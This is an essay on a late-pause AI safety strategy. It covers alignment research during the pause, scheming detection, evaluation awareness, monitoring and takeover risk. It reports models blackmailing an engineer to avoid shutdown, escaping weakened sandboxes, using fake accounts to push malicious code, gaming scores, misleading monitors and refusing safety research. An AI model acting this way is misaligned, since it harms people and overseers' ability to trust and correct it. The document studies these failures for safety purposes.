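Greenblatt and Larsen describe several ways the fourth phase could end well. If the AIs find a method of alignment that takes few resources, they can share it with competitors. If safe methods still take a lot of resources, the leader has to stay ahead or persuade governments to make them compulsory. They also list stopping rivals by force or stealth, for instance by hacking their projects or even taking over the world.

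### Endings without a handoff

A company that finds alignment too hard may decide that no handoff is safe. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that such a company could keep scaling up to Max-C while it pursues another way out.

One alternative is for the company to let rivals overtake it, which the paper calls "self immolation" and Clymer called self-destruction. The company stops improving its models and moves everyone to safety research and preparing for the handoff to AIs. It can then give the results to whichever company ends up making that handoff. According to both the paper and Clymer, the sacrifice would make the company's warnings more credible.

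The main objection is that rivals might ignore the research or use it badly. The authors take this seriously but warn that it is a convenient argument for a company that would rather stay ahead. They think it quite plausible that people will later see stopping as the obviously right choice, comparing it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust even though someone less scrupulous would have taken the job. The comparison is about personal responsibility and leaves open whether stopping would reduce the danger.

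Another option is to improve people instead of trusting AIs. With AI help, researchers might copy human brains into computers, so that minds derived from humans could work at AI speed and judge questions that AIs can't yet be trusted with. The roadmap estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would take three to five years of massive effort, possibly backed by trillions of dollars and government powers. A company with at most a year's lead can't wait that long, and the roadmap calls the idea almost hopeless under Plan C.

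Both alternatives show that Plan C depends heavily on the handoff. A company that uses up its lead without AIs it can trust has no other good option it can carry out alone, and it will be under pressure to convince itself that the AIs are ready.

### The authors' own forecast

Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", even for a company that follows their advice and has leaders who are willing to make large sacrifices. A few months is too short to gain much confidence that the AIs are trustworthy, so the company will have to proceed despite substantial risk because the risk from its rivals is higher.

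The paper predicts a worse outcome in practice. Companies will probably scale past Min-H and Max-C too quickly, then delay any deliberate handoff out of a misplaced wish to keep people in charge. The AIs will take over anyway, because people will be too slow to follow what is happening. The paper favors having companies measure these levels, watch for when they cross them and choose the handoff on purpose.

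Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of superintelligence, has a deeper objection, which concerns Plan A and is quoted in Mowshowitz's survey of reactions. Soares thinks people who use AIs to work on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is that building superintelligence with anything like present methods won't work and that they should back off, but that people are unlikely to listen. He still thinks attempting Plan A could help, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. Plan C has the same weakness, but people would have months instead of years to accept that answer, and a company that did back off would still have to persuade everybody else to do the same.

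The roadmap says a company that catches its AI scheming should reconsider how it uses the model, tell the public, keep records good enough to convince outsiders that it didn't stage the incident, and use the evidence to press for Plan A. Greenblatt and Larsen think governments might remain unconvinced or fail to coordinate a slowdown even if the evidence were good. They therefore write that a company on Plan C should be ready to keep deploying models that it has repeatedly caught misbehaving and that are probably scheming.

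## The work planned for the pause

A company that follows Plan C stops making its AI more capable and puts its staff, computers and AI systems to work on safety. Greenblatt and Larsen describe that work in the safety strategy part of their roadmap, and two earlier plans cover much of it. *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) lists the goals a leading developer would have to reach. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it as a personal view while Anthropic's old scaling policy still applied. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) as advice for a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months.

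The three plans contain largely the same tasks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently, because Hobbhahn thanks Greenblatt for comments and all the authors draw on much the same research. The plans differ mainly on when to do the work, and so on how much a pause would add.

### Security that a pause cannot build

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief could run it without safeguards and would catch up with the leader in a day. Hobbhahn treats strong security as one of two minimum conditions for avoiding catastrophe. The other is that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, does not scheme successfully. A reader objected that things might go well without one of his measures, if only by luck. Hobbhahn replied that he meant the risk would be higher than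 humanity should accept.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the five-level scale that security specialists use. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs or insiders, and one at level 5 can keep out a leading state that has made the company a top target. Hobbhahn wants at least level 4 by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few were perhaps starting on level 4.

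A pause of a few months is far too short to reach level 5, the top of this scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for that level, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers must plan them years ahead. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the think tank IFP, treats the job as a national effort.

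During a pause, a company could still reduce the number of people and AI systems with access to the model weights, fix known security flaws, and hire outsiders to attack its defences. Bowman wants the company to be able to show third parties that it meets the required security standard. If the hired attackers fail, that is some evidence that the defences work, but only against attackers of similar skill. He also expects that the highest level of security may require machines with no outside connection and severe limits on what most researchers can do. Imposing these limits during a pause would slow the company's own safety research.

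The research ideas behind a model need protection too, since a rival that learns them catches up faster and shortens the pause. Bowman points out that a key finding may fit into a few sentences, which departing staff will remember. RAND researchers identified 44 ways to attack such secrets and concluded that they are harder to protect than weights, but that companies could still cut the risk substantially.

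An outsider might also corrupt a model's training so that the model secretly serves them. Greenblatt and Larsen think this would be catastrophic under Plan C, because the company ends its pause by trusting the model's goals. Their possible answers include level 5 security, methods against scheming that might also expose a planted loyalty, and hoping that nobody tries.

### Studying the strongest model

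The company's staff need to find out whether their strongest model is scheming and, if so, what caused it. Hobbhahn suggests going through 100 million real responses, especially from AIs working on long tasks by themselves, and counting how often something like scheming appears. This requires access to a developer's data. The count would be a minimum, because a model that schemes well leaves few traces.

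Greenblatt and Larsen would therefore also study substitutes, which they call misalignment analogies. Researchers might catch a model that began scheming in ordinary training, or change the training to make scheming more likely. They might also train a model directly to act like a schemer, or study one whose behaviour has a similar structure, such as a model that gives conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. The roadmap contains a low-confidence guess that half the value of this research would come from models that had started scheming without direct instruction, a third from the looser analogies, and only a sixth from models trained to imitate schemers. Imitations are the easiest to make, but findings from them may not apply to real schemers at all.

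This work is meant to produce a tested explanation of which kinds of training cause misbehaviour. The team could reasonably call the work finished when it can predict which newly trained models will misbehave before testing them. Finding no misbehaviour in one model would not be enough, because that model could be either honest or good at hiding its misbehaviour.

If staff do catch the model, Greenblatt and Larsen would ideally keep it from finding out. If it does find out, they would test how the knowledge changes its behaviour.

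### Retraining it or going back

Hobbhahn wants companies to decide beforehand what evidence would lead them to leave a model alone, retrain it or discard it. Retraining may just teach the model to hide its scheming better, which is the danger in Karnofsky's story of falling incident counts. Greenblatt and Larsen are unsure whether a company should train against clear cases of scheming at all. They would consider it if the company was going to use the model anyway, had several other ways to detect scheming, or had already given up on control.

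A company can also roll back to a version from before the fault appeared and continue from there by a different method. It then loses capability as well as time. If rolling back undoes two months of progress, a company with a six-month lead has only four months left on the day it rolls back. It can rebuild faster than it built the first time, but only if the method that caused the fault wasn't also the source of the progress.

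A repaired model should behave well on tests that played no part in the repair. Greenblatt, in *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, also wants researchers to favour methods they have some reason to expect will work. If a team tries fifty changes and keeps the one with the best score, that score may be due to luck.

Rolling back or withdrawing a model can also threaten a company's finances and morale. Bowman listed preparations for this because nobody can guarantee how long it will take to make a model safe. A company that has promised its strongest model to customers, or borrowed against the income from it, will be less willing to give it up.

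### Tests the model cannot game

Staff depend on tests at every stage of this work, but the results can be misleading. A scheming model can deliberately behave well during tests. A model with evaluation awareness, which recognises or suspects that it is being tested, may act differently even if it has no plan to deceive. The company can also spoil its own tests by adjusting the model until it passes, so that the scores improve but the model's real behaviour doesn't change.

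*How do we more safely defer to AIs* sets out an order of work. The company first deals with scheming and anything else that would make test results misleading. It then builds the tests, and finally uses them to improve the model without merely teaching it to pass.

The difficulty is that the company wants to know how the AI will handle work that people can't readily check. One way round this is to find problems that look uncheckable to the AI but whose answers people already know or can discover later:

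- Train a model only on data from before a scientific discovery and see whether it makes the discovery.
- Give a model only what people knew in 2005, ask it about AI strategy, and compare its ideas with what happened.
- Set it problems on which safety institutes have unpublished results.
- Have it design a rocket without any test flights, then launch the rocket.

The team can also measure how fast good behaviour declines as the work gets harder to supervise. It deliberately trains a model with poor supervision on short tasks, then judges it with much better supervision on longer ones. Repeating this at several levels gives some basis for predicting how the strongest model will behave on work that nobody can supervise. Greenblatt doubts the results will be that neat.

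People can place some trust in a test if it catches models that colleagues have deliberately built to cheat, and if scores on a reserved set match those on the set used for improvement. Any test can still be gamed. Greenblatt expects a useful signal but not high assurance, and thinks doing all this in a few months would "probably be a huge mess". The work depends on human judgement, which AIs can't easily replace until people trust them.

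### Getting honest research out of AI systems

A company would pause late mainly because strong AIs could do much of the safety research. Hobbhahn imagines the first such AI compressing 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. By Greenblatt's formula, AIs that make AI research labour 15 times as productive would do just under four years' worth of safety research in nine months. Hobbhahn has stronger AIs in mind, but Greenblatt expects safety research to lag slightly further behind as AIs improve, so Hobbhahn's figure looks optimistic.

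Apart from deliberate sabotage, the main reason is that safety research is hard to check. A model trained on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly may learn to produce arguments that people like instead of correct ones.

Hobbhahn puts much of his hope in chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. He would accept up to twice the cost in ordinary use, and five times in high-stakes use, to keep this reasoning readable and faithful to the model's real reasons. Staff can then monitor it for signs of bad intent. Without readable reasoning, the company has to fall back on control and assume that the AI may be hostile.

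The company wants research findings that its staff understand well enough to act on. It can check the AIs by giving them problems whose answers only the staff know and comparing the results with those of human experts. It has to keep checking, because an AI that was honest last month may have changed after further training.

People's time would still limit the work. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers might do better to spend the years before the pause writing 100 detailed project proposals for AIs to carry out later. Bowman expects engineers to remain a bottleneck, since staff won't trust models to freely change the company's systems.

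### The safety case

A safety case is a report giving evidence that a system is safe under stated circumstances. Bowman suggests that the company always keep a few draft cases for different situations it might face, and choose research projects to fill the gaps in them. During a pause, staff would replace the guesses in the relevant draft with results from the actual model.

The case needs reviewers who try to find faults in it. Under Bowman's plan, a separate team inside the company attacks the main claims, and then the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners review the decision. Of the needs Anthropic could not meet itself, he thought the most urgent was for widely trusted outside organisations to make such judgements. He also proposed a test, named after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, for the rules behind the case. The rules pass if outsiders would expect another developer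 that adopted them to behave safely, or at least to fail visibly, even if the person in charge thought the dangers were mostly nonsense.

A safety case that combines several weak safeguards also needs evidence that they fail in different circumstances. Two monitors that each miss one incident in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if they miss the same incidents. Hobbhahn wants experiments on how much safeguards' failures overlap, because he assumes that no single method will be strong enough to rely on by 2027.

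Greenblatt would like to require something like a safety case from developers before each further step, but he doubts there will be time. His own standard is to trust the AIs once that looks better than the alternatives, which allows a handoff on much weaker evidence. A board that applied Bowman's standard could refuse a handoff that Greenblatt would recommend, and the company would have to keep waiting while its lead ran out.

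### Work for rivals and governments

To share a safety method with rivals, the company would need to publish instructions, code and evidence that the method works, while withholding anything that would make rivals' models more capable. That is hard when the method consists of making AIs better at difficult research. Sharing succeeds only if a rival applies the method to its own strongest model, which the company can't compel.

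Evidence of danger might persuade governments to extend the pause or impose it on all developers. Bowman wants simple, rigorous demonstrations as soon as a danger appears in real models. His examples include Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, which found that safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in models. Hobbhahn points out that scientists want a careful paper that rules out other explanations, while officials may respond better to a demonstration in a setting they know. A commenter on his plan wanted more work of this kind, including choosing people to brief senior officials and having them rehearse answers to objections.

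Outsiders should be able to reproduce the demonstration. Governments act slowly, so a company that waits until the end of a three-month pause to present its evidence leaves them no time to respond.

### Three months and nine months

Two hypothetical companies each keep one month of their lead in reserve. One is four months ahead and can pause for three months, or 13 weeks. The other is ten months ahead, slightly more than Greenblatt first assumed for Plan C, and can pause for nine months, or 39 weeks. Suppose one attempt to repair the model takes eight weeks, with three for study, three for retraining and two for testing. These durations are guesses, and real ones could be much longer.

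| Task | Three-month pause | Nine-month pause | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Tighten access throughout | Tighten access and repeat outside attacks | Alongside everything |
| Study, retraining and testing | One attempt, weeks 1–8 | Up to three attempts, weeks 1–24 | Strictly in sequence |
| New tests | Mostly those built before the pause | Fresh reserved tests for each attempt | Alongside study and retraining |
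| AI safety research | Short, closely supervised projects | Larger projects, then a long trial in weeks 25–32 | Projects throughout; trial after a successful repair |
| Safety case | Weeks 9–13, with brief review | Weeks 33–39, with time for outsiders' own experiments | Drafts throughout; decision last |
| Sharing methods | Publish what is ready | Publish, then help rivals try the methods | Alongside, after first results |
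| Evidence for governments | One early demonstration | Repeated demonstrations and briefings | Alongside, from the start |

More staff can speed up tasks that run in parallel, but they help much less with study, retraining, testing and final review, which happen in sequence. *How do we more safely defer to AIs* allows one overlap, in which the team begins improving the model against its tests before ruling out scheming. Some of that work will be useless if the model turns out to be a schemer. If there is clear evidence of scheming, Greenblatt would move staff from the tests to removing the scheming.

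The company with three months loses the long trial, most of the outside review and, above all, a second attempt at repair. If the first repair fails in week 8, the company has to trust a faulty model, keep working until rivals overtake it, or use its reserve.

The value of extra attempts depends on the tests. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of fixing the model, and a model that is still faulty has a 10% chance of passing. One attempt then gives a 40% chance of a sound model and a 6% chance of a faulty one that staff wrongly approve. If staff can make up to three attempts and stop at the first pass, the figures rise to 73% and 11%. The longer pause is clearly better, but it also gives a faulty model more chances to pass, and that risk grows if staff reuse the same tests, so the nine-month calendar includes new ones.

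Greenblatt suggests that a trial could last a fifth of the time the AIs would later spend running the project, so an eight-week trial would correspond to 40 weeks of later work. At 50 times human speed, each AI would do nearly eight years of work in the trial. Where checking the work is as hard as doing it, people could examine only samples, so even after a nine-month pause the company would be trusting a great deal of unchecked work.

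### How much the pause adds

Bowman expected most of the work to happen in a preparation period, before AI could do every job a person can do remotely. Hobbhahn has to schedule nearly all of it for that period, because his imaginary company will hardly pause. Greenblatt and Larsen also want early preparation, but expect to get much more done once strong AIs can help.

The case for preparing before the pause is strongest for tests. Greenblatt and Larsen think that building the test beds could be most of the difficulty, and a company can start on them with weaker models. If it can find the people without slowing its other work, starting early uses up none of its lead. A company that spends the first six weeks of a 13-week pause building tests it could have built earlier has seven weeks left, too few for even one eight-week attempt and a five-week review.

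Staff may also prepare for the wrong problems, because the model does not exist yet. Hobbhahn assumes that future AIs will resemble present ones, and concedes that their reasoning may become unreadable. Monitors that work by reading it would then be nearly useless. Bowman accepts that early tests will seem remote from current practice, but argues that getting one right takes many attempts and that capabilities advance quickly. His argument is stronger for tests than for fixes, since a fix that works on a weaker model may not work on a stronger one.

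The pause itself mostly adds work that needs the finished model. Staff can study and repair that system, run a long trial and have outsiders examine the results. The extra time also lets people understand what the AIs have found, which they can't do in advance.

Bowman's final standard is much harder to meet. Before a company builds AI substantially beyond human ability, he wants it to have "fully, perfectly solved" either alignment or a related problem whose solution would rule out a catastrophic loss of control. His list ends there because later mistakes would be too hard to correct. Greenblatt and Larsen would hand over to AIs with far less certainty, partly because they hope the first trusted AIs will finish the work. If Bowman is right about the standard, a company would need an extraordinary research success to meet it in nine months, however well it had prepared.

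Companies may also neglect the preparation. Bowman made staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of the early period, subject to strict safety rules, and that takes many of the same engineers and computers as the preparation. Hobbhahn admits that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning. In January 2025 he was planning for two to three years of preparation, most of which have now passed. A company that neglected tests in that time can still build some during a pause, but it can't make up then for neglecting secure buildings and hardware.

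## What months of alignment work have achieved

A five-month pause is worthwhile only if five months of work on a strong model can change what the developer may safely do next. Bowman and Hobbhahn had to guess at this when they drew up their plans. By December 2026 researchers had published measurements, most of them from work Anthropic did while it kept training stronger models. The results show how quickly a developer can reduce faults it already knows about. As far as anyone can tell, none of the experiments involved a capable schemer, but a company that ends its pause by handing over to its AIs has to rule out scheming.

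### Training Claude out of blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's email learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May, was prone to this, but Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored zero on the same kind of test.

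Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company got there in six months. They concluded that the misbehavior came mostly from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, whereas the model in the blackmail test could use tools and act. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it absorbed in pre-training, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

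The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues compared this with other kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4, averaging results from tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas; the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
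| Similar dilemmas; the AI also gives its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone did little to reduce misbehaviour, even though every one showed an AI resisting nearly the same temptation as in the test. Adding the reasons for that conduct helped much more. The advice data needed only a small fraction of the material to work, although in those conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives an opinion. Much depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude rewrote to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

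They also trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a similar experiment, the improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This was a fairly gentle test, because the rewards were for harmless behaviour.

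Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, directly on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In the experiments, direct training also left the results of broader audits unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A company in the last weeks of a pause would be tempted to use it because it produces good test scores quickly.

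In six months, without pausing development, Anthropic traced one kind of misbehaviour to its source and nearly eliminated it on the tests it had. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they have no systematic evidence of how well the methods work as models grow. They also say Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic.

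### A twelvefold fall in a little over three months

A more dramatic improvement came in 2026, after embarrassing failures. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, reported another. Its testers had switched off Claude Mythos 5's cyber safeguards, deliberately given it internet access, and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to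 Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic blamed poor security and two alignment faults in the models, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes the company had made in the month since its first report.

Anthropic published the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. One test used a sandbox, a closed computing environment, that was deliberately weakened so that a model could get out if it tried. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3%. The documentation appeared 102 days after Anthropic's first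 incident report, so the company had only slightly more time than the three months Hobbhahn considers the longest acceptable delay.

This is the best evidence so far that a short period of work can greatly change how a frontier model behaves. Two recent models had almost the same result, so luck in a single training run probably doesn't explain it. But at a rate of 3.1%, the model still broke out in about one scenario in 32. Anthropic also ran the test itself, and a single before-and-after comparison can't show which of its changes made the difference. If the company trained its newer models on cases resembling the sandbox test, the improvement may be as narrow as Sonnet 4.5's on blackmail.

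In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues were more optimistic and thought that teaching principles could carry over to very different situations. Both may be right, because the earlier experiments used older, mostly smaller models and a limited set of tests. Those experiments also gave some reason for concern. After training on the constitution, a model's answers about what Claude believes differed from its answers about what it believes itself, and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5.

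### When the model suspects a test

When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

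Evaluation awareness on this scale weakens the measured gains because a test can only show how a model behaves under test conditions. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the scenarios. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is then

measured rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when unsuspecting).

If a is 96% and the measured rate is 3.1%, all the misbehaviour could in principle have come from the 4% of scenarios in which the model suspected nothing. Its rate in those scenarios could be anywhere from zero to about 78% (0.031 / 0.04). The 78% is not an estimate, because the 96% and 3.1% come from different tests, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it. The calculation shows only that a low average reveals little about how a nearly always suspicious model behaves when it suspects nothing. The company needs to know how the model behaves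 in ordinary use, where it might be suspicious far less often.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked people because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its justifications for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar faults, though less prominently. A model that thinks a simulation permits bad behaviour will look worse in tests than in ordinary use, unless it makes the same excuse there, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the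 model thinks nothing is real.

A model that suspects its victims are imaginary has less reason to hold back, while one that suspects it is being graded has more. If Mythos 5 mostly had the first suspicion and Mythos 5.2 has the second, that change could explain some of the fall from 39% to 3.1%. In the case of the July incident, XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested and found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree over whether better training or awareness of evaluation explains the improvement.

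Evaluators can narrow the uncertainty by making tests more realistic or by looking inside the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a testing set-up whose output none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data, but that was in April, several model generations ago. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because it may recognise a test without writing that down. With such access, they can adjust the model's internal activity during a test to see whether its behaviour changes, as evaluators did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

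Work of this kind is becoming more necessary because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Hobbhahn's plan for the pause relied heavily on readable reasoning, and a company that paused in 2027 might have to do without much of it.

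### AI agents as alignment researchers

The case for a late pause depends on strong AIs doing much of the safety research. In 2026 several teams, mostly in Anthropic's programme for visiting researchers, tested whether AIs could do this.

An early example was an agent that repairs safety faults in other models by choosing what further training they need. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that the agent reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to break its rules), and did better than methods that don't adapt as they go.

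In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents a more fundamental problem. People may one day have to supervise AIs that are smarter than they are. To imitate this, the researchers took a small, weak model as the teacher and a stronger one as the student, and asked how well the student could learn from the teacher's unreliable judgements. They scored each method by the share of the gap that it closed:

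(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach at most 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a shared forum for findings, then worked for five days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

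The agents' methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, which was still twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's real training systems, the gain was half a point and could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they set up that trial badly, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they worked with.

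The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and skipped the teacher. On the coding problems, they wrote and ran tests to get the answers. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

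By August the agents were doing better on a harder task. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. It never saw the test questions. A separate monitor read its code and rejected methods that copied from a stronger model or used test data. The score rewarded progress on all the tests for a fault together, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one.

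In every case the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents developed methods against a single test instead of a variety of tests, the methods did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, against an average of 20% for the human proposals, according to Anthropic. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the faults, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact,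 though a second try might well have fixed this. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. They see the result as a reason for people to build the tests, agents to search for methods and people to refine what the agents find.

The trial closest to a real pause had a weaker model try to align a stronger one, the reverse of the usual order. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial safety training but had missed most of the later stages. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full safety training, scores 72%. The trial went much better than the April attempt on Sonnet 4, perhaps partly because Sonnet 5 worked directly on the large model instead of transferring a method from a small one.

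The 65% figure has some limitations. Sonnet 5 used that same audit to choose the best attempt, and Anthropic's own training had broader aims. The two models also scored nearly the same on an index of general capability, 156 and 158, so the trial provided little evidence about supervising an AI much smarter than its supervisor. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks.

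Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In two-thirds of these, the agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its proposals. The agents mostly revealed their cheating in their written reasoning, though Anthropic concedes that future models may not. Human reviewers can also miss cheating. Another research group reviewed its own agents' logs and found that a researcher who knew the task well had overlooked a worker agent gaming the score.

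Souly and her colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when they tested Claude models on AI safety research, but two of the models often refused to do the work. A company that discovered such refusals in the first week of a pause would lose time correcting them.

The August study's new title covers only "well-characterized" alignment failures and drops the word "reliably". The narrower title fits the evidence better. Agents have made rapid progress on faults that already had a good test, but for scheming, building the test is a large part of the problem.

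### How much research fits into five months

These experiments make it tempting to multiply the length of a pause by the speed of the agents, but people still have to do part of the work. Suppose AI makes a share p of the research s times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. A pause of T months then yields

T / ((1 − p) + p / s)

months of progress at the old pace. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI triples the speed of 60% of the work, the divisor is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and five months yield about 8.3 months of progress. If it makes that 60% instant, the divisor is 0.4 and the yield is 12.5. Faster AIs can't raise it any further, because the remaining 40% already takes up the whole five months.

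| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Yield of five months at triple speed | Yield if that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.3 months | 7.1 months |
| 60% | 8.3 months | 12.5 months |
| 90% | 12.5 months | 50 months |

Tripling the speed of 90% of the work saves as much time as making 60% of it instant. So a company preparing for a pause may gain more by finding ways to delegate more of the research to AI than by waiting for a faster model. In Clymer's example, eight months yield 80 months of progress, which requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

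Time spent checking AI's work reduces the gain from using it. Suppose AI does 60% of the work instantly, leaving people with 40%. Five months would then yield 12.5 months of progress. If people need a sixth as long to verify AI's share as to do it themselves, their workload rises to 50% of the original, and five months yield 10 months of progress. Verification may take much longer than that for research whose results nobody can score automatically.

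Nobody has measured p for alignment research as a whole. It was high in the August study because agents did the reading, coding and experiments. People chose the faults and checked each proposed test by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck. Agents have nothing to optimise for faults that nobody can yet measure, so p could be far below 60% for those faults.

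### What extra time is worth

Amodei argues that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 but is valuable now because the models have changed. In his September essay, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. The blackmail experiments support him. Researchers could not have studied this behavior properly in a chatbot that only talked, but once they had a model that could act, they found the cause and a remedy within months.

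But Amodei does not claim that a few months would be enough. He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He does not estimate by how much, and the "even" suggests that he would like more time. His year already includes help from AI, so five months of AI-assisted work are less than half of it, even if they yield 12.5 months of old-style progress. At that rate, one year would yield 30 months of such progress and two years would yield 60.

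He has also tied the figure to a slowdown by all the leading companies together, which he says would let them do the work without losing commercial advantage or America's lead. This would suit the head of a leading company, since every company would keep its place. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but he is not describing a company that gives up its lead.

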